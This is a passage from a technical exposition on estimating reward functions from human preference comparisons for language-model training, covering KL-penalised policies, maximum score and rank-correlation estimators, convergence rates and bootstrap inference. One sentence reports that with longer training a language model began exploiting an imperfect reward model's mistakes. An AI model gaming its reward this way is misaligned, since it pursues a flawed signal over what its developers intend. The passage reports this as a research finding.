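| 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 0, 2, 6 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0, 2, 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
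| 0, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The first two rows have the same order and range of rewards, but the middle response is more than twice as likely in the second. Best-of-$n$ sampling would give identical results for both.

Doubling all the rewards also changes the policy if $\beta$ stays at 1. If the developer instead sets a KL budget and chooses the $\beta$ that uses it up, multiplying the rewards by a positive number multiplies the required $\beta$ by the same number, so the policy stays the same. With a budget of 0.57, for example, rewards of 0, 2 and 6 require $\beta = 2$, which gives the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 with $\beta = 1$.

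A budget does not correct the relative sizes of the gaps, as the last row shows, but it can reduce the loss in true reward. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, the policies in the first two rows have average true rewards of 2.65 and 2.38. Much of that difference arises because the second policy stays closer to the reference. At the first policy's KL divergence, the wrong gaps give an average of 2.61. If the budget were at least $\log 3$, or 1.10, the optimal policy would always give the best response, so it would be enough to know which response is best.

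### One budget for many prompts

If each prompt has its own budget, its rewards can have their own scale. But usually one penalty applies to all prompts, so the scales must be comparable.

Suppose two prompts each have three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the two prompts, is 0.57. With the correct rewards, the KL divergence is 0.57 on each prompt, and the policy gives the best response with probability 0.84. If the reward model doubles every reward for the second prompt, the average reaches the limit when $\beta$ is about 1.4. The KL divergence is then 0.34 on the first prompt and 0.81 on the second, and the best response has probability 0.73 on the first and 0.93 on the second. Training has moved the policy too little on the first prompt and too much on the second, although the relative gaps between rewards within each prompt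 are correct.

Wrongly assuming a common link can cause this error, as in the earlier example of poems and proofs. If the common link holds and the responses are varied enough, the single scale it identifies is sufficient for a shared budget.

Kallus expresses the same correspondence by solving the policy formula for the reward. The true reward equals a quantity computed from the optimal and reference policies, multiplied by an unknown positive scale, plus a constant for each prompt. For a KL penalty, that quantity is $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The scale is the same for every prompt, so the policy contains the same information as a reward identified up to scale and these constants.

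### Choices with chance outcomes

Rankings are also insufficient when an action can have more than one outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A safe action always yields a reward of 0, and a risky action yields −10 half the time and a prize the other half. The outcomes rank the same whether the prize is worth 11 or 9, but the risky action averages 0.5 with a prize of 11 and −0.5 with a prize of 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case.

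Annotators who compare the three outcomes without making mistakes prefer the prize to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. Both reward functions therefore fit even unlimited data perfectly, but they lead to opposite actions.

Noisy choices with a common link could settle whether to take a gamble at even odds, even if nobody knew the link. The gamble is worth taking when the reward gap between the prize and the safe outcome exceeds the gap between the safe outcome and the loss. Under a common link, this holds exactly when the prize is chosen over the safe outcome more often than the safe outcome is chosen over the loss. At other odds, the decision can also depend on how much larger one gap is, because a gamble with probability $q$ of winning is worth taking when the ratio of the first gap to the second exceeds $(1-q)/q$.

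Even when the answer is identified, finding it may take a lot of data. Under the logistic link, the safe outcome is preferred to a prize worth 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and an outcome worth −10 is preferred to the safe outcome about once in 22,000. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the prize would be preferred to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time, and the safe outcome would be preferred to the bad one 73.1% of the time. The expected difference between these two rates would still reach two standard errors only after about 4,000 comparisons of each pair.

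Knox and colleagues also construct tasks without any randomness in which errorless comparisons are insufficient, because rewards add up over several steps. Suppose one route ends immediately with a reward of −5, and another takes two steps with equal rewards. The longer route is better if each step is worth −1, for a total of −2, but worse if each is worth −3, for a total of −6. Annotators who compare single steps prefer either step of the longer route to the −5 step in both cases, so their answers don't show which route is better.

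One proposal is to have annotators judge decisions rather than outcomes. An annotator would then prefer a good gamble to the safe action even after seeing the gamble lose, and these preferences would identify the optimal actions even if the annotators' choices contained no noise. But annotators must already be able to recognise a good decision.

When a language model samples its responses, which policy is better can depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose one policy always gives the middle of three responses, and another gives the best or the worst with equal probability. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the policies average 1 and 1.5, so the second is better. With rewards of 0, 2 and 3, they average 2 and 1.5, so the first is better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise all the changes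 to a reward function that preserve its ranking of every policy. When a task consists of giving one response to each prompt, their result allows only multiplying all rewards by the same positive number and adding a constant for each prompt.

### Why noisy choices can reveal more than noiseless ones

Annotators who make mistakes can provide more information than annotators who don't, because how often they make mistakes depends on the reward gap. Annotators who never make mistakes give the same answers whether three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. Under the logistic link, annotators choose the middle response over the worst 73.1% of the time in the first case and 88.1% in the second.

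Skalse and colleagues show that if people can compare any possible sequences of steps in a reinforcement learning task, including single steps and empty sequences, logistic choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The empty sequence fixes the additive constant because its total reward is zero. If people compare only complete sequences, an additive constant remains unknown, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that it does not affect which policy is optimal.

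Errorless comparisons of the same sequences never determine the reward function's scale, and they can leave much more undetermined. In some tasks, any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero gives the same answers. Such a transformation can change the optimal policy, so errorless comparisons do not guarantee that a developer can find that policy.

Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not have this advantage. If someone prefers the better response 90% of the time in every pair, regardless of the gap in reward, their choices reveal only the order of the responses. A developer who has nine annotators judge each pair but keeps only the majority's verdict also loses much of the information about the gaps.

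### The case for order alone

Sun and colleagues take the opposite position. They argue that a reward model's purpose is to find better responses, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They call this requirement order consistency. The Bradley-Terry model also estimates the probability of each choice, which they regard as a potentially harder problem that developers need not solve.

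An alternative is to split each comparison into two examples, labelling the winner 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict whether a response will win, and the log-odds of its prediction serve as the reward. This allows the use of standard methods such as decision trees, without a network built around reward differences.

The experiments included more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models replaced human annotators and provided the true reward. In the main comparison, each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models and were less affected by wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

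Comparisons between responses to different prompts improved the results further. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger reward gaps, which make labels more accurate. The benefit was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality.

These experiments support order consistency for best-of-$n$ sampling, which depends only on how the reward ranks responses. They do not test whether order consistency is enough for reinforcement learning, which Sun and colleagues avoided partly because repeating it for every setting would have taken too much computation. The theoretical guarantee is also narrow, because it assumes that the reward model agrees with more than 85% of the noisy labels. In the experiments, the label error rate was as high as 38%, and at that rate even the true reward would agree with only 62% of the labels.

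In reinforcement learning, a reward function can order responses correctly and still produce the wrong policy. Suppose the true rewards in the three-response example are 0, 1 and 3, the link is logistic, and each response faces the other two equally often. The responses win 15.8%, 42.5% and 91.7% of their comparisons, so a perfect classifier would assign rewards of 0, 1.37 and 4.07, after we set the lowest to zero. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for these rewards gives the best response 92% of the time instead of 84%. Setting a KL budget instead of fixing $\beta$ would remove nearly all of this error, because the second gap is still about twice the first, but order consistency doesn't guarantee that the gaps will keep their proportions.

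### Same order, different training speed

The policy formula describes the end of training, but developers usually stop well before then. Razin and colleagues show that two reward models with the same ranking can also differ in how quickly training improves the language model.

The important quantity is the variance of the reward across the language model's likely responses. Suppose the model gives the middle and best responses 49.5% of the time each, and the worst 1% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have a variance of 1.03, whereas 0, 2.9 and 3 have a variance of only 0.09. In the second set, the two likely responses have nearly equal rewards, so training only weakly favours one over the other.

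Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold if everything else is fixed. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This happens when the accurate model gives all the likely responses nearly equal rewards, while the inaccurate one gives a single good response a much higher reward than the rest, so its mistakes among the others hardly matter. The second proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which is not true of real language models.

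In their experiments, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models kept the true ranking but compressed the gaps between rewards, so its variance was only 0.11. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly, but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses, though these figures come from only a few reward models.

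Scale alone does not explain the difference, because Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards before comparing them. In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards by a larger number did not change the pattern either. They suggest this is because a larger multiplier also amplifies the noise in training.

These results show that getting the order of rewards right is not enough for reinforcement learning, but they do not show that the true gaps between rewards are ideal for it. The true reward had a variance of 0.26, lower than that of any of the five imperfect reward models. Early in training, using an imperfect model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the language model began to exploit their mistakes.

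## Maximum score: estimating a reward from which response usually wins

If the reward can take any form, the median condition reveals only the order of the responses to each prompt. It can reveal much more if the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$r(x, y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x, y),$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ lists features of a response, such as its length or the number of sources it cites, and $\theta$ lists their weights. The economist Charles Manski proposed an estimator for this kind of model in 1975 and analysed the case of two options further in 1985. Its only assumption about the noise is the median condition, so every pair of responses can have its own choice link.

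### The estimator

For comparison $i$, write $d_i$ for the feature difference, which is the features of $y_1$ minus those of $y_0$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Weights $\theta$ predict that $y_1$ wins when $\theta \cdot d_i$ is positive. The maximum score estimator chooses the weights that predict the winner in the largest share of comparisons:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \Big( z_i\, \mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot d_i \geq 0\} + (1 - z_i)\, \mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot d_i < 0\} \Big).$$

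The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change any prediction, so researchers fix the scale by convention, for example by giving $\theta$ a length of 1.

Developers already compute this share when they evaluate reward models, under the name of pairwise accuracy. Maximum score uses it as the training objective.

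Suppose there are two features and three comparisons, and the winner's features minus the loser's are (2, −1), (−1, 4) and (1, −2). With weights of 1 and 1, the winner's score minus the loser's is 1, 3 and −1, so these weights predict two of the three winners. Weights of 3 and 1 give differences of 5, 1 and 1, and predict all three. Any other positive weights also predict all three if the first is between 2 and 4 times the second.

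Ties like this occur in every finite sample, because a small enough change in the weights usually changes no prediction. Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that Manski defined the estimate as the whole set of maximisers. He proved that this set shrinks to the true weights as the sample grows, if the conditions for identification hold.

### When the winners determine the weights

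Let $p(d)$ be the probability that $y_1$ wins when the feature difference is $d$, and compare the true weights $\theta$ with rival weights $b$. The two predict different winners only when $\theta \cdot d$ and $b \cdot d$ have opposite signs. The median condition implies that in these cases the true weights favour the response that wins more often. With unlimited data, therefore,

$$\text{accuracy}(\theta) - \text{accuracy}(b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|2p(d) - 1| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot d \text{ and } b \cdot d \text{ have opposite signs}\}\Big].$$

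This difference is never negative, so no other weights can be more accurate than the true weights. The true weights are the only maximiser, up to scale, if every other direction predicts a different winner from theirs on a positive share of comparisons. Two conditions on the features ensure this.

The first condition is that the feature differences span the feature space, so that no weighted combination of features always has the same value for both responses. If the number of characters were always exactly five times the number of words, we could shift weight from one to the other without changing any reward. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, also fails this condition because it is the same for both responses.

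The second condition is enough continuous variation. In Manski's version, at least one feature has a nonzero weight, and the difference in that feature has a positive density everywhere, whatever the differences in the other features. Call it the first feature, suppose its weight is positive, and scale that weight to 1. Write $d = (d_1, \tilde d)$ and $\theta = (1, \tilde\theta)$, and take a rival $b = (1, \tilde b)$. Because the differences span the space, $\tilde\theta \cdot \tilde d$ and $\tilde b \cdot \tilde d$ differ in a positive share of comparisons. In those comparisons, $\theta$ and $b$ disagree whenever $-d_1$ falls between these two values, which has positive probability by the density condition. A rival that puts a zero or negative weight on the first feature disagrees with $\theta$ when $d_1$ is far enough from zero in one direction.

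Few features of text can vary without limit, but for comparisons it is enough that the feature differences have a positive density in some small ball around zero, which means that the data include close comparisons of every kind. The differences on which two directions disagree form a wedge that reaches zero, so part of it lies inside any such ball.

The model needs no intercept because "$y_1$" is an arbitrary label for one of two responses. In a study of commuters, by contrast, an intercept could capture the general appeal of cars over buses. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) traces the median condition to Manski's random utility model, in which the two noise terms are independent draws from one distribution. Chen, Lee and Sung (2013), in *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model*, use the weaker assumption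 that swapping the two noise terms leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The difference between the noise terms is then symmetric around zero, so its median is zero.

Annotators who favour whichever response they see first would violate this assumption. If the developer randomises the order and assigns the labels $y_0$ and $y_1$ independently of that order, the bias cancels on average, and two responses with equal reward each win half the time.

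Chen and colleagues note that even when the weights are identified up to scale, the model determines only whether a choice probability is above or below one half. It doesn't determine how much one more cited source would raise a response's chance of winning.

### Features that take only a few values

Suppose the features are the number of sources a response cites and the number of worked examples it contains, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. A difference of (1, −1) means that $y_1$ has one more source and one fewer example. With unlimited data, we find that $y_1$ wins 55% of the time when the difference is (1, −1), 48% when it is (1, −2) and 51% when it is (2, −3). The median condition turns these figures into three inequalities:

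$$w_1 - w_2 > 0, \qquad w_1 - 2w_2 < 0, \qquad 2w_1 - 3w_2 > 0.$$

The first two imply that both weights are positive and that $w_1/w_2$ lies between 1 and 2. The third raises the lower limit to 1.5, so the ratio lies between 1.5 and 2. More comparisons with the same three differences cannot narrow this range.

Each percentage's distance from one half affects only how much data it takes to find the range. An observed share is two standard errors from one half after about 400 comparisons if the true share is 55%, 2,500 if it is 48%, and 10,000 if it is 51%.

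Comparisons with a difference of (3, −5) would narrow the range of 1.5 to 2, because they show whether the ratio is above or below 5/3. Every ratio in that range implies that $y_1$ usually wins when the difference is (3, −4), so we can predict this without having seen any such comparison, and seeing more of them would not narrow the range. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (2025) develops a classification rule that extrapolates in this way to feature values with few observations.

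Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on each weight when every feature is discrete. The weights must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the possible weights. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification* (2024) reports that a version of this problem takes trivial time to compute.

Sometimes no weights satisfy the inequalities. If a response won 55% of the time with a feature difference of (1, −1), 52% with (1, −2) and 48% with (2, −3), the first two reward differences would have to be positive, but the third, which is their sum, would have to be negative. Either the reward is not linear in these features or the median condition fails. Komarova proposes several ways to proceed when this happens.

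A choice probability of exactly one half causes a different problem. If (2, −3) won exactly 50% of the time, the model would imply $2w_1 = 3w_2$, which fixes the ratio at 1.5. Maximum score cannot use this information, because predicting either response gives the same expected accuracy. With unlimited data it would accept any ratio between 1 and 2. In a finite sample, one response usually wins slightly more often by chance, so the estimated range is 1 to 1.5 about half the time and 1.5 to 2 the other half, however large the sample is.

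Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026) show in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* that this happens to a wide class of estimators. In the example, 1.5 is an endpoint of both ranges, so it is in the estimate in almost every sample, while any other ratio is in it at most about half the time. To fix this, they propose an estimator that keeps only the values whose probability of being in that estimate exceeds a threshold between one half and one. On data from the 2019 UK general election, it gave a smaller set of possible weights than maximum score did.

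### Why the error shrinks at the cube-root rate

With continuous features, maximum score converges slowly to the true direction. A direction at a small angle $\delta$ from the true one predicts different winners only for comparisons in a thin wedge, which contains a share of the data proportional to $\delta$. Within the wedge, the true reward gap is at most of order $\delta$, so the better response's probability of winning exceeds one half by a margin of only that order. The expected loss of accuracy is the product of the share and the margin, which is of order $\delta^2$.

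In a sample of $n$ comparisons, only those in the wedge affect the difference between the two measured accuracies. There are about $n\delta$ of them, and each moves the difference by $1/n$ in one direction or the other. The random error in the difference is therefore about $\sqrt{n\delta}/n = \sqrt{\delta/n}$. The data can rule out the rival only when the expected loss exceeds this error, and the two are equal when

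$$\delta^2 \approx \sqrt{\delta/n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \approx n^{-1/3}.$$

If the objective changed smoothly with the weights, the random error would be of order $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ instead, and the same calculation would give the root-n rate.

For example, suppose there are two features whose differences are independent standard normal variables, the true weights have length 1, and the difference in noise is also standard normal. The true weights predict 75% of the winners. A direction 10 degrees away disagrees with them on 5.6% of comparisons, and its accuracy is about 0.48 percentage points lower. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of the difference in measured accuracy between the two is about 0.75 points. At 5 degrees, the true difference in accuracy falls to a quarter, 0.12 points, but the standard deviation falls only to 0.53.

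The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated angle. The figures for maximum score use the large-sample formulas that *Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence* (Chiang and Rafi, 2026) gives for normal data. The last column is for maximum likelihood with the correct probit link.

| Independent comparisons | Maximum score | Known probit link |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8° | 2.6° |
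| 8,000 | 3.4° | 0.9° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68° | 0.08° |

Not knowing the link multiplies the error by about 2.6 with 1,000 comparisons and by about 8 with a million.

Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved the cube-root rate in 1990 and also found the distribution of the error. In large samples, $n^{1/3}$ times the error behaves like the value of $s$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{G}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top V s.$$

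Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a random Gaussian curve that represents the sampling noise in accuracy, and the matrix $V$ describes how quickly expected accuracy falls from its maximum. With two features, only the angle is unknown, and the error follows a rescaled Chernoff distribution, which is symmetric and has slightly lighter tails than a normal distribution.

Chiang and Rafi cite a 1986 result by Gary Chamberlain showing that no regular estimator can reach the root-n rate under the median condition alone. A regular estimator is, roughly, one whose error distribution does not change abruptly when the true model changes slightly. Each feature difference can have its own link, so a change in the links can hide the effect of a small change in the weights, except on comparisons where the usual winner changes. The share of such comparisons shrinks to zero as the change in the weights does.

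### Smoothing the objective

Joel Horowitz showed in 1992 that a faster rate is possible if the choice probabilities vary smoothly. His estimator replaces the step in the objective with a smooth curve $K$ that rises from 0 to 1, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n (2z_i - 1)\, K\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot d_i}{h}\right).$$

If $K$ were a step, this would equal accuracy minus a constant. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the smoothed step. Only comparisons with an index within about $h$ of zero have much influence on the estimate, and there are about $nh$ of them, so the random error is of order $1/\sqrt{nh}$. Smoothing also introduces a bias. If the choice probabilities have $s$ derivatives, a suitable $K$ keeps the bias down to order $h^s$. The bias and the random error balance when $h$ is of order $n^{-1/(2s+1)}$, which gives an error of order

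$$n^{-s/(2s+1)}.$$

With $s = 1$ the rate is the cube-root rate, so halving the error takes 8 times the data. With $s = 2$ the rate is $n^{-2/5}$, and halving the error takes 5.7 times the data. With $s = 4$ it takes 4.8 times. The rate approaches root-n as $s$ grows but never reaches it. In 1993 Horowitz proved that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate under the same smoothness assumptions.

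The smoothed estimator also has a normal distribution in large samples, so standard methods can provide confidence intervals. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, note that it requires stronger assumptions and that the usual corrections for its bias work poorly when the amount of noise varies between comparisons. The second drawback is serious because such variation is the main reason to prefer the median condition to a common link.

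Splitting the data and averaging the estimates can also reduce the error. *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (Shi, Lu and Song, 2017) divides a dataset into $S$ groups, computes the maximum score estimate in each and averages the results. With $m$ comparisons per group, the error is of order $S^{-1/2} m^{-1/3}$, compared with $S^{-1/3} m^{-1/3}$ for a single estimate from all the data. Averaging reduces the random errors but not the bias that the groups share, so the number of groups must grow more slowly than the seventh root of the total number of comparisons. For a million comparisons, that root is about 7, and 7 groups would reduce the error by about 28% if the constants were favourable.

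### Confidence intervals

The ordinary bootstrap draws $n$ comparisons from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. Abrevaya and Huang showed in 2005 that the bootstrap gets this variation wrong for maximum score, even in large samples.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain why the bootstrap fails by comparing it with real sampling. In real sampling, expected accuracy falls smoothly, like a parabola, as the weights move away from the truth. In the bootstrap, the original sample serves as the population, and its accuracy is a jagged step function. At a distance of order $n^{-1/3}$ from the estimate, the parabola has fallen by an amount of order $n^{-2/3}$, and the random bumps in the sample's accuracy are of the same order. The bootstrap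 estimates are therefore based on a curve of the wrong shape.

Their repair puts the parabola back. Write $M_n$ for accuracy in the original sample, $M_n^*$ for accuracy in a bootstrap sample and $\hat V$ for an estimate of $V$. Each bootstrap estimate then maximises

$$M_n^*(\theta) - M_n(\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top \hat V (\theta - \hat\theta),$$

with one weight fixed to set the scale. Subtracting $M_n$ removes the jagged curve and leaves only the resampling noise. The only new ingredient is $\hat V$, which we can estimate from how accuracy changes when we move the weights by small steps, or from the second derivative of Horowitz's smoothed objective.

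Other methods draw samples smaller than $n$, but Patra and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the size chosen, and that a good size is hard to choose. They estimate a smooth density for the feature differences and a smooth function for the choice probabilities, then generate new datasets from these. Their method did best in their simulations, but a smooth density is very hard to estimate with more than a few features.

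Rosen and Ura construct a test that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations. Suppose we want to test whether $b$ is the true set of weights, and we pick 100 comparisons using only their features. If $b$ is correct and the labels are independent, each response that $b$ favours wins with probability at least one half, so the probability that $b$ predicts 40 or fewer of the labels correctly is at most 2.8%. Rosen and Ura apply this idea to many groups of comparisons at once and adjust for doing so. Their test controls the rate of false rejections in samples of any size, whether or not the weights are identified.

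### When labellers and prompts recur

The rates above assume independent comparisons. In practice, one labeller judges many pairs and the same prompt can appear many times, so the noise can be correlated across comparisons because of a labeller's tastes or a prompt's peculiarities. Chiang and Rafi analyse maximum score when the data form a complete grid, as they would if each of $N_1$ labellers judged a pair of responses to each of $N_2$ prompts.

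They find that the error can be normally distributed and shrink like $m^{-1/2}$, where $m$ is the smaller of $N_1$ and $N_2$. One labeller's accuracy on a single comparison jumps as the weights change, but that labeller's average accuracy over all possible comparisons changes smoothly. Differences between labellers therefore contribute a random error of order $\delta/\sqrt{m}$, and balancing this against $\delta^2$ gives an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. A probit model has the same rate on such data, so leaving the link unknown does not slow convergence.

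Dependence can make the estimates less accurate. If we ignore constants, $m^{-1/2}$ is 0.1 with 100 labellers and 100 prompts, whereas 10,000 independent comparisons would give $10{,}000^{-1/3}$, or about 0.046. Once labellers' shared tastes are the main source of error, more comparisons from the same labellers barely improve the estimates. A developer who treated all 10,000 comparisons as independent could report confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

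The error also has a cube-root term, which is about $m^{-1/6}$ times the size of the normal term. This ratio is still 0.46 when $m = 100$. The cube-root term becomes the main term if labellers and prompts affect the features but not the noise. The error then shrinks like $(N_1 N_2)^{-1/3}$, as if every comparison were independent.

Chiang and Rafi adapt the repaired bootstrap by reweighting whole labellers and whole prompts instead of single comparisons. Their version overstates the cube-root term by a factor of 1.26, so its intervals tend to be too wide in large samples.

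Most preference datasets would not satisfy this theory's assumptions. Labellers usually see only a small fraction of the prompts, so the grid is mostly empty. The feature differences must also vary continuously for each labeller and for each prompt. That is plausible if each labeller sees freshly sampled responses, but not if everyone judges the same two responses to a prompt, because the prompt then fixes the feature difference.

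### Computing the estimate

Sample accuracy is piecewise constant in $\theta$, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods can't use it to find improvements. With two features, a simple method finds the exact maximum. The direction of $\theta$ is an angle, and the predicted winner of each comparison changes at two opposite angles. We can sort these angles and check the accuracy once between each pair of neighbours.

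The number of cases grows rapidly with the number of features. For 10 features and 1,000 comparisons, the possible weights can fall into about $5 \times 10^{21}$ regions, each with its own set of predictions. If some weights predict every winner, linear programming finds them quickly, but with noisy labels there are usually no such weights. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Florios and Skouras showed in 2008 how to find exact solutions by mixed-integer programming, which is practical for problems of moderate size.

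Horowitz's smoothed objective has a useful gradient, and Kallus suggests that developers could use it to train language models. But the objective can have many local maxima, so the result may depend on where training starts. Replacing the step function with the logistic loss makes the problem convex when the reward is linear, though the estimate may then depend on the shape of the link.

### Why flexible rewards are not identified

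The identification argument requires every other candidate reward to predict a different winner from the true reward in some comparisons. This can fail when the reward is flexible, because rewards with different shapes can predict the same winners. Suppose a number $q$ between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a response, and its reward is $q + aq^2$. For every $a$ above −1/2, the reward rises with quality, so all these rewards predict the same winners. But the reward for a response of quality 0.5 is halfway between the lowest and highest rewards when $a = 0$, and only 27% of the way up when $a = 10$.

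This reward is linear in the features $q$ and $q^2$, which vary continuously and whose differences span the plane. The variation is still insufficient, because

$$q_1^2 - q_0^2 = (q_1 - q_0)(q_1 + q_0).$$

The two feature differences always have the same sign, and the second is never more than twice the size of the first. The data therefore contain no pair in which one response has the higher $q$ and the other has the higher $q^2$, and only such pairs would reveal the relative weights. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in conditional moment inequalities* (2015) makes the general point that continuous features do not guarantee identification.

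Kallus argues that the problem affects almost any class of rewards much richer than linear rewards. If a class is flexible enough to allow a small bump in the reward differences in one region, their shape and scale can change while every sign stays the same. A neural network that can make such changes has many parameter settings with exactly the same accuracy, even on unlimited data.

Training only a final linear layer on fixed features from a language model would make the reward linear in its parameters again, but might not make it identifiable. The features may include several functions of the same underlying quality, such as $q$ and $q^2$. There may also be thousands of features, whereas the rates above apply when the number of features stays fixed as the data grow.

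Kallus still sees practical value in maximum score because it would align a language model with some reward that predicts the usual winners. That is enough for best-of-$n$ sampling, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps between responses. Maximum score uses only the sign of each gap. If the same link applies to all comparisons, comparing the gaps with each other uses more of the information in people's choices, and for linear rewards it can reach the root-n rate.

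## Rank correlation: comparing comparisons with each other

If all comparisons share the same link, $y_1$ wins more often in comparisons where its reward lead is larger. Aaron Han based an estimator on this fact. It takes two comparisons at a time and checks whether their predicted reward differences are in the same order as their outcomes.

### The estimator and the AUC

Let $d_i$ again be the feature difference in comparison $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise. The estimator that Han (1987), in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model. The maximum rank correlation estimator*, proposed is

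$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{z_i > z_j\}\, \mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot d_i > \theta \cdot d_j\}.$$

A pair of comparisons adds to the sum exactly when their labels differ and the one labelled 1 has the larger index $\theta \cdot d$. The two comparisons don't need to share a prompt.

If we count ties as half and divide the objective by the number of such pairs of comparisons, we get the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn comparison labelled 1 has a higher index than a randomly drawn one labelled 0. The number of pairs doesn't depend on $\theta$, so maximising rank correlation also maximises the AUC.

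There is a simpler way to write this when the link satisfies $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$. Let $a_i$ be the winner's lead in comparison $i$, meaning its predicted reward minus the loser's, which is negative if the prediction is wrong. We can label any comparison 1 or 0 by choosing which response to call $y_1$. Its index is then $a_i$ with label 1 and $-a_i$ with label 0. Two comparisons are in the right order when $a_i > -a_j$, or

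$$a_i + a_j > 0.$$

Kallus recommends this version because it uses every pair of comparisons, whatever their original labels.

A wrong prediction doesn't count against the weights here when it is paired with a right prediction whose lead is larger in absolute value. In the earlier example with three comparisons, weights of 1.1 and 1 give the winners leads of 1.2, 2.9 and −0.9. The third prediction is wrong, but the sum of any two leads is positive.

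### Same accuracy, different AUC

Suppose half of all comparisons are easy, with a true reward gap of 3, and the better response wins 90% of them. The other half are hard, with a gap of 1, and the better response wins 60%. The two responses in each comparison are shown in random order. The true reward predicts the winner 75% of the time. A reward that swaps the gaps, giving 1 to the easy comparisons and 3 to the hard ones, does equally well because every gap keeps its sign, so maximum score can't distinguish the two rewards.

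If two comparisons are drawn at random and one is easy and the other hard, the prediction with the larger gap determines the sign of $a_i + a_j$. The easy comparison has the larger gap under the true reward, which predicts it correctly 90% of the time, while the hard comparison has the larger gap under the swapped reward.

| Two comparisons | Share of draws | Right order, true reward | Right order, swapped gaps |
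|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy | 1/4 | 90% | 90% |
| Both hard | 1/4 | 60% | 60% |
| One of each | 1/2 | 90% | 60% |
| AUC | | 0.825 | 0.675 |

(With two easy comparisons, both predictions are right 81% of the time, and in another 18% one is right and the other wrong, which is a tie.)

A reward with the same gap everywhere would have an AUC of 0.75, equal to its accuracy. Only the order of the gaps matters, so gaps of 100 and 1 would also give an AUC of 0.825.

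### Why the true index has the highest AUC

Kallus proves that no index has a higher AUC than the true one under a common link. Write $p(u)$ for the probability that $y_1$ wins comparison $u$. Draw two comparisons $u$ and $v$ independently, and suppose that exactly one of them has label 1. The chance that it is $v$ is

$$\frac{p(v)\,(1 - p(u))}{p(v)\,(1 - p(u)) + p(u)\,(1 - p(v))},$$

which is above one half exactly when $p(v) > p(u)$. The best guess is therefore always the comparison with the higher $p$. Ranking comparisons by $p$ makes the best guess for every pair of comparisons at once, so nothing can have a higher AUC. Under a common link $p = F(t^*)$, where $t^*$ is the true reward difference and $F$ is increasing, so ranking by $t^*$ gives the same order.

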